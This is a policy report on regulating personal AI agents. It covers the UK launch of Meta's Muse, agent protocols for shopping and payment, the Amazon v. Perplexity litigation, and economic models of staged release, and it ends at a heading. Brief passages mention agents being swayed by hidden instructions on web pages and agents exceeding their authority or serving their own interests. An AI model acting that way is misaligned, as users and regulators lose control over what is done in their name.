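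In autumn 2025 the forum issued a call for views on agents and held discussions with industry. It concluded that the technology was developing faster than anyone could check it. According to the law firm Wiggin, the forum suggested that companies could release an agent's capabilities a few at a time, which would allow real-time monitoring. Businesses asked for consistent standards across the four regulators. Some also complained that privacy rules took a long time to work through, and said that small companies in particular needed clearer guidance.

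In January 2026, Liz Kendall and Peter Kyle, the cabinet ministers for technology and business, praised regulators for putting growth "at the heart of operations" and wanted them to keep up the momentum. They did so in a template letter, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (Kendall and Kyle, 2026). A regulator that held up a popular product would probably have had to justify itself to ministers, although the letter did not forbid anyone to enforce the law.

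In March 2026 the CMA published guidance on how consumer law applies to AI agents, and the four regulators published a joint DRCF study, *The Future of Agentic AI*. The study sorts AI systems into five levels of autonomy, which the law firm Ashurst lists as tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. The last two are still largely theoretical. Muse seems to fit "operator" best, because it carries out a whole task but returns to the user for decisions.

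The study also covers who is responsible when an agent does harm. A fault can be hard to trace when one company supplies the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it. But as Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* explains, no British regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence from an organization. Muse is a relatively easy case because Meta fills all three roles.

By autumn the regulators were preparing for particular products. On 30 October they published the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on their work so far and how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November they wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers. According to the DRCF's page for the letter (2026), it was meant to update ministers on work "to support the responsible deployment of personal AI agents in the UK" and set out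 what the regulators expect of companies.

The letter also contained a complaint that, while some companies had come forward early, "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). The passage names no company, so it is unclear whether Meta was among those that had come forward early. Eight days after the letter, Muse became the first agent from a Big Tech company to launch in the UK, according to *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK* (Clifton, 2026).

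### What existing law allowed

No British law requires a licence for a personal agent as such. The regulators' powers depended on how Muse handled people's data and money and affected their rights as customers.

| Regulator | Its interest in a personal agent | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Personal data of users and the people they deal with | The company must assess serious privacy risks, and consult the ICO if it can't reduce them | Orders to stop using data, and fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover |
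| CMA | Misleading claims and unfair terms | No approval needed | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, without going to court |
| FCA | Payments, credit, insurance and investment advice | The company needs authorization for any regulated service | Supervision of authorized firms, and prosecution of unauthorized ones |
| Ofcom | Illegal or harmful content, where the agent counts as a search or social service | No approval needed | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue |

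The only real requirement to get permission before launch comes from financial law. Providing a regulated financial service in Britain without authorization is a crime, and the FCA warned that companies can't avoid the requirement by calling themselves technology providers, according to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026). An agent can compare kettles without a licence, but it may need one to recommend a particular pension fund or arrange a loan.

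A software update could add one of those functions overnight. The FCA expects some agents to need authorization at launch and others to come within the rules as they evolve (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). It is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. No inspector reviews each new version, so the company has to recognize when an update brings its agent within the rules. That leaves the first judgment about risk to the people who want to release the product, as NASA's rules did before the Challenger disaster.

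The FCA's advice also came late for a company about to launch. The regulator published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026) on the morning Muse became available. It followed with examples of good and poor practice on 30 November, when it called for clear limits on what agents may do (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). None of this created new law, and Meta's lawyers could have worked out the main points themselves. A small developer might have found the examples more useful a few months earlier.

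Data protection law gave the ICO a weaker form of advance control. A company planning risky uses of personal data must first assess the dangers in writing, but it must wait for the ICO's advice only if it finds a high risk that it can't reduce. The ICO's statement on the launch mentions no such consultation over Muse. The ICO can, however, enforce the duty to assess risks. In October 2023 it provisionally found that Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had not properly assessed the risks of its chatbot My AI. It closed the case the following May after Snap did a more thorough review, but the chatbot remained available throughout.

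The ICO has much more scope to act on Muse than it would on OpenClaw, because the exemption for purely personal use does not cover Meta. An agent that reads a user's mail also reads messages from friends, doctors and landlords, none of whom agreed to Meta's terms. The ICO says it told Meta before launch that both users and "the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data.

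Consumer law matters most when an agent makes a mistake. If Muse books a non-refundable hotel for the wrong weekend, the hotel has done nothing wrong and will probably keep the money. Whether Meta has to compensate the customer depends partly on its terms and conditions, and under British law an unfair term does not bind a consumer. On the day of the launch, the CMA (2026) told suppliers that their terms must not surprise customers about "where responsibility lies if something goes wrong".

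### What Meta agreed to

The CMA had been in talks with Meta for "several weeks", since the company gave notice of its plans. Meta then changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers, and the talks are continuing. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) notes that the CMA did not disclose which clauses had changed. The headline uses the word "required", but the CMA's own account mentions no order. Still, Meta presumably knew that the CMA, which was asking for the changes, could later fine it about $20 billion.

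People outside the talks can compare Meta's published British terms with its American ones, but not with whatever version the CMA saw first, so they cannot tell whether Meta accepted more liability for the agent's mistakes or merely reworded a few paragraphs.

Meta has separately committed to a "voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme" with the data protection regulator, the ICO. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says the scheme will let the regulator examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. The statement doesn't specify how long the scheme will last, how often Meta will report or what it will measure. It also doesn't say whether any of the reports will be public or what happens if Meta stops sending them.

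Earlier schemes failed over the details that are missing from this one. Uber withheld the trip reports it owed California, and Facebook's outside auditors approved its privacy controls despite the Cambridge Analytica leak. If Meta chooses which failures to count, the ICO could receive regular reports that leave out the important failures. A useful scheme would at least record how often Muse acts without permission, how often it sends information to the wrong person, and how often users reverse its actions.

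One clear advantage of the voluntary scheme is that the ICO can begin learning about Muse while it has few British users, without first showing that Meta has broken the law. Leaving the scheme would not necessarily keep Meta's records private, because the ICO also has a legal power to demand information.

The regulators have also asked the public to report problems with Muse and other agents through a single form. People will notice a wrong hotel booking, but few will discover that their agent overlooked a cheaper hotel or shared too much information with a shop. The form will therefore be better for finding obvious failures than for measuring how often agents fail.

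The CMA and ICO also published advice for users, such as starting in the agent's most limited mode and checking whether a permission covers one task or is ongoing. The CMA encourages users to review their settings regularly, though many will probably soon stop, given how people behave with approval requests. The CMA still holds suppliers responsible for making an agent's risks and controls clear, since they know far more about the product than their customers do.

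### The United States and the European Union

American users got Muse 11 weeks before British users. Congress had passed no law on personal agents, but Meta's 2019 settlement with the FTC over Facebook requires the company to carry out and document a privacy review of each new product before releasing it. Meta does the review itself, and the FTC does not have to approve the result. Britain has an arrangement for reporting to a regulator, but it is voluntary.

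Muse launched in the European Union on 7 December, 13 days after Britain. Meta's announcement, *Meet Muse* (2026), suggests using it to look for handmade gifts at Berlin's Christmas markets. European regulators had delayed an earlier Meta product, but that doesn't show that they caused Muse's three-month wait after the American launch. In June 2024 Ireland's data protection authority asked Meta to pause its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and Meta put off the European launch of its chatbot, Meta AI. The chatbot arrived in March 2025, about a year and a half after its American launch.

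No similar request over Muse is publicly known, and Meta is not known to have explained the timing. The company may have needed the time for legal work or translation, or may have preferred to expand country by country. It was evidently not waiting for European shops and travel companies to connect their services, since Faisal reports that local partners will follow later.

It is also unclear whether Meta changed the product for Europe. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) reports that European users decide separately what Muse may read in a connected account, whether Meta may use their conversations to improve its models, and whether to approve a particular email or purchase. Separating these choices is good design, because someone who lets an agent read their calendar has not agreed to help train Meta's models. But Meta may offer the same controls elsewhere.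 Hutchinson's *Meta launches Muse in the EU* (2026) points out that the launch has not settled worries about privacy and how much of a user's data Muse can reach.

Muse launched in the EU and Britain less than two weeks apart, although the EU has a general AI law and Britain does not. This gives little support to the common claims that European technology law keeps new products away or that Britain's more flexible approach attracts them. The EU AI Act may have been only a small obstacle for Muse, since it does not treat an agent that books trips as high-risk.

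### Between escape and early governance

Britain's regulators understood what Muse was and had some power over it before it reached the public. They had described the main risks in March, when OpenClaw had already demonstrated several of them. Americans used Muse for eleven weeks before it reached Britain, which gave the regulators a chance to learn from a larger market. Nobody in Britain depended on Muse yet, and Meta was an identifiable company with a great deal to lose.

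San Francisco had a similar opportunity in 2018 and used it to cap its scooter fleets. British regulators could not have capped the number of Muse's users, because Parliament had given them no power to do so. To stop the launch, they would have needed evidence that Meta was breaking the law, and most of it could come only from people using Muse. They could have pressed Meta to hold back the riskiest functions at first, in line with the forum's own suggestion. Neither the CMA nor the ICO mentions any such condition in its statement on the launch.

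The regulators defend their approach by arguing that existing law already covers these products, that agents could save people time, and that talking to companies early prevents harm that a fine could only punish afterwards. Ofcom's Cristina Luna-Esteban told an event in Parliament that it was ready to use its existing powers where necessary but wanted to support safe adoption of AI, according to the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*. At the same event, William Malcolm of the ICO argued for dealing with design problems early in development rather than after release. The regulators' approach also fits Collingridge's advice, because a negotiated change in terms is easy to reverse if it proves mistaken.

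The British launch was therefore a limited form of early governance. The regulators obtained some changes and a flow of information before launch, and kept their stronger powers for later. They may need those powers once millions of people have connected their email and bank accounts to Muse, when ordering its withdrawal would be far more disruptive. Even then, a fault that Meta could fix in a week would be manageable, as ChatGPT's four-week absence from Italy showed.

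Critics of the government want more than the enforcement of existing law. On 1 December, a group of organizations and experts wrote to the prime minister to protest the "continued failure" to regulate AI on the basis of human rights. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), they complain that ministers missed a 14 November deadline to answer a parliamentary committee's report on the subject. The letter is about AI in general, so it is better evidence of dissatisfaction with ministers than of any failing in how regulators handled Muse.

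Tom Loosemore, who helped found Britain's Government Digital Service, approves of the regulators' firmness with companies. But he observes that they mainly protect consumers, while agents will also deal with public services on behalf of citizens. Those services are universal and their decisions can be very serious, so he does not want the rules for using them to be based on the rules for online shopping. Shoppers can usually return a wrong purchase, but someone whose agent misstates their income on a benefit claim may lose money they need for rent, or have to repay an overpayment later and convince an official that they did not lie.

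Loosemore argues that if the government waits for agents to arrive, it will let the big technology companies decide how agents use public services. Waiting has some merit, because officials don't yet know which tasks people will delegate, and a ban could hurt those who find the forms hardest to complete. But the government could set provisional terms without settling everything, for example by letting agents look up information while requiring a person to confirm any claim or tax return. It runs many of the websites involved, so it has more direct control over this use of agents than over almost any other. A week before Muse arrived, Loosemore knew of nobody senior in government who had published a position on agents using public services.

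## Protocols, payments and website access: who writes the rules for agents

A government can decide how agents use its own websites, but companies own most of the places where people shop. Amazon began blocking Muse from its store twelve days after Meta launched it in the United States. No law required or clearly forbade this.

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy walking boots in size 42 for no more than $150. The agent has to connect to a search service, prove whom it acts for, get into a shop's website and pay. It should also leave a record in case the wrong boots arrive. Private companies wrote most of the new standards for these steps.

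### Following one purchase

The agent will probably use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, to search a shop's catalogue. A service that supports MCP gives the agent a list of things it can do, such as "search products", and the information each one needs. The language model picks one and sends a request in the agreed format. Connecting five agents to 100 services would take 500 separate connectors without a shared format, but only 105 implementations of MCP, one for each agent and service. If the shop has its own agent, the two agents can exchange messages through Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025.

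Proving whom the agent acts for is harder. Most services rely on OAuth, an older standard for letting one app into an account on another. The customer logs in to the shop and approves certain uses, and the shop gives the agent a digital token to present instead of a password. The token shows that the customer gave the agent access to the account, but not that the customer wanted to buy these boots.

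The shop's website also has to let the agent in. Programs that visit websites normally identify themselves with a short line of text, the user-agent string, which is easy to fake. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, an approved agent instead signs each request with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature against a public list. Visa developed the protocol with Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites and could block an agent from millions of them at once.

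Agents can pay in at least two ways. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published in September 2025, the agent gives the shop a token that works only there and only up to a set amount. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced the same month with more than 60 other companies, uses signed "mandates". Customers sign the final basket if they are present. Otherwise, they can sign instructions in advance, such as to buy size 42 boots for up to $150 by Friday, and the shop can check the basket against those instructions.

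The mandates also record what the customer approved, but they can't show why the agent chose this pair. It might have been influenced by a commission or a hidden instruction on a web page. Any record of the reason is in the agent maker's own logs, which the company can keep in whatever form it likes.

| Step | Main standard | Who controls it | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting to services | MCP | A foundation set up in December 2025 under the Linux Foundation, an open-source software organization | More than 10,000 public services by December 2025; OpenAI, Google and Microsoft support it |
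| Dealing with a shop's agent | A2A | The Linux Foundation, since June 2025 | More than 150 supporting organizations by mid-2025 |
| Proving authority | OAuth | The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open technical body | Nearly universal for account access, but older than AI agents |
| Entering a website | Trusted Agent Protocol, alongside each site's own terms | Visa, and each site's owner | Hundreds of test purchases by Visa and its partners by December 2025 |
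| Paying | Agentic Commerce Protocol; Agent Payments Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe; Google and its partners | Long lists of partners, few figures for purchases |
| Leaving a record | None in general use | Each company | Not comparable between companies |

MCP is the most established of the new standards. The payment standards are much less widely used. A few hundred test purchases are only a demonstration when Visa handles more than 250 billion payments a year. OpenAI let ChatGPT users buy directly in the chat from September 2025, but in March 2026 it began sending them to merchants' own checkouts instead.

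### How a standard gets locked in

The economist Brian Arthur explained in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how a standard can win even when many users would rather have another. In his model, people arrive one at a time and permanently choose one of two standards. Each person prefers one standard but also benefits from every earlier user of the one they pick. For a shop choosing a payment protocol, the benefit would be the customers whose agents already use it.

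Take a user who prefers B by a margin d, and let s be the value of each additional user. That user will still choose A if

s × (A's users − B's users) > d

With d = 10 and s = 0.1, A needs a lead of more than 100 users. From then on everyone chooses A, because people who liked A better were going to choose it anyway.

If half of the newcomers prefer each standard by the same margin and they arrive in random order, the lead changes by one user at a time until one standard is more than 100 users ahead. This takes 101², or 10,201, arrivals on average, and luck decides the winner. But luck matters only when opinion is evenly split. If 60% of newcomers prefer B, the chance that A gets 101 users ahead first is practically zero.

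A head start is much more powerful. If A signs up 101 users before B exists, every later user chooses A, including the 60% who would have preferred B. A company with a huge existing customer base can create such a lead on the day it launches, so the model is more worrying for agents than Arthur's emphasis on small historical accidents might suggest.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two other economists, doubt that markets often get stuck this way. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they examined the favourite example, the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived even though the rival Dvorak layout was faster. They found that much of the evidence for Dvorak came from a poorly designed wartime study, in which Dvorak himself was probably involved. A more careful government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. They also noted that leaders often lose. Sony's Betamax video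 recorders went on sale before VHS, but VHS tapes could hold a whole film and VHS won. Microsoft Word likewise later overtook WordPerfect.

They argue that if B is better, someone can make money by moving people to it, for instance by paying the first users to switch. This can't happen in Arthur's model, because nobody in it owns B, sets its price or looks ahead. The objection is strong for features that customers notice. It is weaker for a feature such as a full record of an agent's decisions, which would mainly help people in a dispute and might embarrass the company that kept it. If the winning protocol leaves out such a record, rivals have little to gain by adding it.

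Bridges between protocols weaken lock-in further. Suppose translation software lets users of each standard get a share b of the benefit of the other's network. A's lead then counts for only the remaining share, and the lead it needs rises to

d ÷ (s × (1 − b))

With b = 0.9, A needs a lead of more than 1,000 users instead of 100, and with a perfect bridge no lead is enough. Companies are already building bridges. Google and several retailers launched a broader shopping standard in January 2026 that works with MCP, A2A and the Agent Payments Protocol, and Stripe sells shops a single connection to several companies' agents. IBM instead merged its own agent protocol into A2A in 2025. However, a bridge can't supply information that one side never collected, such as a customer's signature on the basket when the protocol didn't require one.

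### Amazon against Perplexity

A common format doesn't help an agent if the shop refuses it access. The first big lawsuit about this concerns Comet, a web browser that the AI start-up Perplexity released in 2025. Comet works much like Chrome but includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity released Comet anyway and chose not to identify the Assistant in the browser's user-agent string, because doing so would have allowed Amazon to block it.

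Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from the 1980s, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The trial judge thought the case was close, but on 9 March 2026 she ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store while the lawsuit continued. The appeals court put her order on hold about a week later and overturned it on 4 August.

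The main question in the appeal was who "accesses" Amazon when an agent shops there. Comet runs on the user's computer. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address. Amazon replied that Safari does not navigate a shop by itself, and that Perplexity's servers were directing the agent. The judges sided with Perplexity because its servers never contacted Amazon's. In their view, the user accessed the store, using the Assistant as a tool.

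The Ninth Circuit judges were also worried about the consequences of Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking law, which is mainly a criminal statute. If Perplexity was violating it, Perplexity's customers might be guilty of helping. The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", but stressed that it was not creating a general law of AI agents. A footnote left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service.

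Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. No ruling on the amended complaint has been reported.

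Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use a password without seeing it. Muse's legal position may be weaker than Comet's, because each Muse agent runs on Meta's virtual machines. If the agent's browser runs there too, Meta's computers contact Amazon's, and Meta would lack the main fact that protected Perplexity.

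Amazon argues that any app that buys from another business for a customer should respect that business's decision not to take part. It compares this to food delivery, and the comparison has some merit, since delivery apps used to list restaurants without asking them, a practice California banned from 2021. But Amazon also has advertising revenue at stake. It earned over $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers who pay to appear higher in search results, and an agent may ignore those placements. Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, orders from other companies' websites, and in early 2026 small retailers complained that it had listed their products without permission.

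The contract claim is awkward for Amazon too, because its conditions of use bind the customers who accepted them. Amazon needs more to win against an agent's maker, such as proof that the maker also accepted the terms or led customers to break them. Closing the customers' accounts would be simpler, but retailers seldom want to do that.

Meta, which faces access restrictions at Amazon, has imposed similar ones itself. From January 2026 it barred other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service. Italy's competition authority had ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the rule in Italy, which shows that competition law can sometimes change a platform's access rules within weeks.

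### Identification in exchange for access

Perplexity's reluctance to identify its agent is a problem for the most common policy proposal in this field. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to information such as its maker and past incidents. A shop could then check an agent before dealing with it, and an investigator could trace a harmful act. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and colleagues, adds ways to tie an agent to a responsible person, report incidents and undo an agent's actions. But an identifier also helps a shop turn an agent away or track a customer across sites. Companies have a reason to hide their agents as long as the ones that identify themselves are the easiest to block.

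Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a draft of his AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. It would require agents to identify themselves and, in exchange, require large platforms to let them in. Users would have a "right of delegation", meaning they could appoint an agent to shop, post or change settings for them on the same terms as if they did it themselves. The June draft covered platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*.

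Agent makers would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes their duties as similar to those of a fiduciary, such as a trustee, who must put a client's interests first. An agent would have to follow the user's instructions, avoid self-dealing and keep records that an auditor could check in real time. Its maker could not use the user's data for advertising. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, wrote in Tech Policy Press that the draft would also stop platforms from supplying "double agents", assistants that work for the platform at the user's expense.

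Biometric Update reported that the June draft would still let a platform refuse an agent whose maker had not registered, had repeatedly enabled fraud or had ignored a user's decision to withdraw consent. Platforms would have to report refusals to the FTC, which could review them. Amazon could therefore demand that Muse identify itself, but could not refuse it just because it belongs to Meta. Meta would have to keep the information Muse gathers out of its advertising business.

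The bill has two large gaps. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it is written for agents that use a special software interface and doesn't address agents that operate the user's own browser. Comet works that way. The bill also doesn't settle who pays when an agent misunderstands an instruction or follows a hidden one. By the summer it had not moved beyond a Senate committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

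Much of the technical detail would fall to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which would identify open protocols for proving who an agent is and what it may do, or develop them where none exist. In February 2026 NIST launched a programme on how agents connect, identify themselves and stay secure, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). It invited banks, hospitals and schools to describe their problems, and released a concept paper on agents' identity and authorization, as the law firm Pillsbury reported. This work is at an early stage, and NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so shops and card companies can adopt something else in the meantime.

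### Who pays for the wrong boots

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies lawyers' long experience with people who act on behalf of others to AI agents. Like a human broker, an AI agent may know things its client doesn't, exceed its authority or serve its own interests. Clients pay brokers by results, monitor them and sue them if necessary, but Kolt doubts that these remedies will carry over to AI agents, which are hard to monitor because they make thousands of decisions a minute for reasons nobody can fully understand. He therefore calls for new legal and technical infrastructure to make agents' actions visible and to settle who is liable for them.

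In the United States, it is fairly clear that an agent can make a contract. Since 1999, 49 states have adopted a model law under which software can conclude a deal even if no person reviewed it. It is less clear who bears the loss from a mistake. American rules on bank payments generally do not treat a payment as unauthorized if the customer gave their card or password to the person who made the payment, and it is uncertain whether an AI agent counts as such a person.

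European consumer law has a more basic problem. Christoph Busch, a German law professor, argues in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, that the law assumes a human is looking at a screen. A shop must get customers to acknowledge explicitly that placing an order obliges them to pay, and it is unsettled whether an agent can do this for them. European law also protects shoppers, but not agents acting for them, from deceptive web design.

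Busch wants to write the legal duties into the protocols. A payment protocol could, for example, block an order until the shop had sent its returns policy in a form the agent could read. This would enforce some rules far more reliably than inspectors could. It wouldn't work for every duty, since software can check that a returns policy arrived but not that its terms are fair. It would also give whoever maintains the protocol considerable influence over how the law works in practice. Busch adds that an agent that asks before every purchase needs lighter rules than one that buys without asking.

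### Which layers are still open

CERRE contrasts agent shopping with the platform economy, which had consolidated before the EU wrote its main platform rules. The contrast is broadly right for 2026, but some layers of agent shopping have settled much faster than others.

MCP would now be hard to replace, because the largest AI companies and thousands of services have built on it. It is still fairly easy to amend, and its maintainers published four versions in its first year. A government that wanted a new security feature would therefore do better to propose it to them than to sponsor a rival protocol.

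How agents identify themselves is less settled. OAuth will probably survive in some form, but Visa, Google and the internet's technical bodies are still working out how an agent should prove its authority. In early 2026, NIST was still only asking questions. One option for governments is to act while such standards are being written, which here would not mean undoing anything that millions of people already use.

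The protocols that agents use to make payments are new, little used and increasingly able to work together. Even a leading company can still drop a design, as OpenAI's change of course in March 2026 shows. The card networks beneath these protocols are decades old and will probably carry the payments whichever protocol wins. Regulators could therefore oversee agent payments through the banks and payment companies they already supervise.

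The rules for website access are the least stable of the three. Two courts each changed the rule for Comet within five months, and a ruling on the contract claims could change it again. Amazon blocked Muse in one evening and could unblock it as quickly if the two companies made a deal. Private deals could settle which agents get access before any court or legislature does. They would favour agents whose makers have something to offer Amazon over start-ups and people running OpenClaw at home, who have little to bargain with.

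Standards for record-keeping and rules on liability have hardly begun to settle. There is no common log format for a new rule to displace, and a company can start keeping better logs without persuading anyone else to change. But the logs need to exist before a dispute arises. If the wrong boots arrive and the agent's maker kept no record of why the agent chose them, a later law could still determine who is liable, but the customer may be unable to prove what went wrong.

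## When to act: the cost of waiting and the options

Because of Collingridge's dilemma, a government has to weigh the benefits lost by holding back a safe product against the damage done by releasing a harmful one. An example with invented numbers shows how to compare the two.

### A two-year example

Suppose a company wants to release an agent that can spend money without asking its user first. Each year the government blocks it, the public forgoes a benefit of £4 billion. There is a 10% chance that the agent is harmful, perhaps because criminals can easily redirect its payments. If it is harmful and everyone has it, it does £20 billion of damage in the first year, and the government then withdraws it for the second year. Undoing the release costs another £30 billion, because shops have rebuilt their checkouts around the agent and people have given up their old ways of paying.

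The example also assumes that the damage and the cost of undoing are proportional to the number of users, and that a year of use by a tenth of the public would reveal a harmful agent. The expected losses over two years are as follows.

| Decision | Benefit forgone | Damage | Undoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 5.4 |
| Release to a tenth of the public, then decide | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 4 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 4.5 |
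| Ban the agent and learn nothing | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Ban it for a year while other countries' experience settles the question | 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.4 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |

The term 0.1 × 4 is the expected loss of the second year's benefit, which the public forgoes if the agent proves harmful. The ban that produces no evidence about whether the agent is harmful lasts both years, because lifting it after the first would expose everyone to the original risk. The expected loss from lifting it is 0.1 × (20 + 30) = 5, while the loss from another year of the ban is only 4.

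If a share x of the public gets the agent in the first year, and the government knows the truth by the end of it, the expected loss is

4(1 − x) + 0.1 × 50x + 0.4 = 4.4 + x

The best release is therefore the smallest one that still reveals the harm. A government loses slightly less by relying on other countries, but this works only if one of them goes first. If every government waits for the others, each loses 8.

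If the cost of undoing falls from 30 to zero, the loss from full release drops to 2.4, while the loss from the small release stays at 4.2. Full release is the best choice as long as undoing costs less than 20. The best choice can therefore depend on how entrenched the agent would be after a year, even when the chance and size of the harm are the same. If undoing costs 30, full release is still best when the chance of harm is below 8%.

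A small release might also miss the harm. Let q be the chance that it reveals a harmful agent, and suppose the government releases the agent to everyone in the second year unless it has seen harm. The expected loss becomes

3.8 + 0.7q + 5(1 − q) = 8.8 − 4.3q

The 3.8 is the benefit forgone and the damage done in the first year. The 0.7q is the loss from withdrawing a harmful agent from a tenth of the public and going without it for a year. The last term is the loss from missing the harm and releasing the agent to everyone. The total is lower than the 5.4 for immediate full release only if q is above about 0.79, so the trial has to catch a harmful agent roughly four times in five. A trial would probably reveal stolen payments, but it might miss harms that depend on how many people have agents, such as thousands of agents rushing to buy the same concert tickets.

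### How economists model learning about harm

Economists disagree about when to release a risky technology largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn that it is harmful.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which industries can switch, one at a time, to a new technology whose productivity grows faster than the old one's. The new technology may be capable of causing a disaster, after which some of the industries that have switched can't go back. The key assumption is that people learn about the danger over time, however few of them use the technology, so nobody needs to adopt it to find out whether it is safe.

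In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology causes a disaster after 20 years on average. By the paper's formula, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls only to about 13% after ten years without a disaster, and to about 8% after 20. The best course is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, reaching every industry after about 40 years. If the technology improves more quickly, adoption should take almost 60 years, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's power. The example models a whole economy with deliberately simple risks, so its figures can't be used to decide how long to delay a single app.

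Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harm shows only through real use. In his two-period model, the chance of noticing it equals the share of the public that has adopted the technology. Let b be the benefit in each period, d the damage if the technology is harmful, μ the chance that it is, and δ the weight given to the second period. If the government can reverse the release for free, releasing to everyone is worth

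b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The third term is the benefit in the second period, which people get only if the technology has proved safe. With b = 4, d = 20 and δ = 1, a government that considered only the first period would allow the release if the chance of harm was below 20%. If it also counts the value of what it learns in the first period, it should accept a chance of up to 33%.

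Gans finds that if nobody can reverse the release, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic government more cautious and may make a pessimistic one bolder. A government inclined to approve the release should hold part of it back until it knows more. One inclined to refuse might allow limited use, since only use can show that its fears were wrong.

Gans defends his assumption by observing that laboratory tests find a product's direct effects but miss those that arise once people change their behaviour. A new social media algorithm, for example, might look harmless in a test and still have broad effects later. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's plain-language summary of his work, makes the practical point that "the case for a pause is a case for learning about those harms".

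In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for general readers, Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. His formal model only partly supports that advice. If a tenth of the public uses a product, the chance of noticing the harm in the model is no more than 10%, far below the 79% needed to justify the small release in the two-year example. Small experiments are useful only if someone looks for harm much more carefully than the public would.

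*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. In their model, the company knows at least as much as the regulator and wants to expand more than society would like. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. Under this limit, the regulator sets the largest scale the company may reach in each period, revises that cap as evidence comes in, and doesn't intervene while the company stays below it.

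The worst case is a company that knows nothing the regulator doesn't. The regulator's best option is then to set the pace itself, and the speed limit has the same effect. A company with private knowledge can depart from that pace only by going slower. Because it wants to expand faster than is best for society, it will slow down only if it sees a danger or expects to learn about one, and then society benefits too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

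For example, an agent that started with 100,000 users and could at most double its users each month would need almost seven months to reach 11 million, while Muse took two. The regulator could speed up the schedule if a few months passed without trouble, or freeze it after a serious failure.

The model's key assumption is that a company can never reduce the scale of the technology once it has expanded, which is only partly true of software. A company can switch off a faulty payment feature in an hour, though shops and customers may take far longer to adjust. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not specify who should set the limits or how to enforce them.

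Governments can act at six points, from before a product launches to long after people have come to rely on it. Acting later usually requires less foresight but more power.

### Approval or registration before launch

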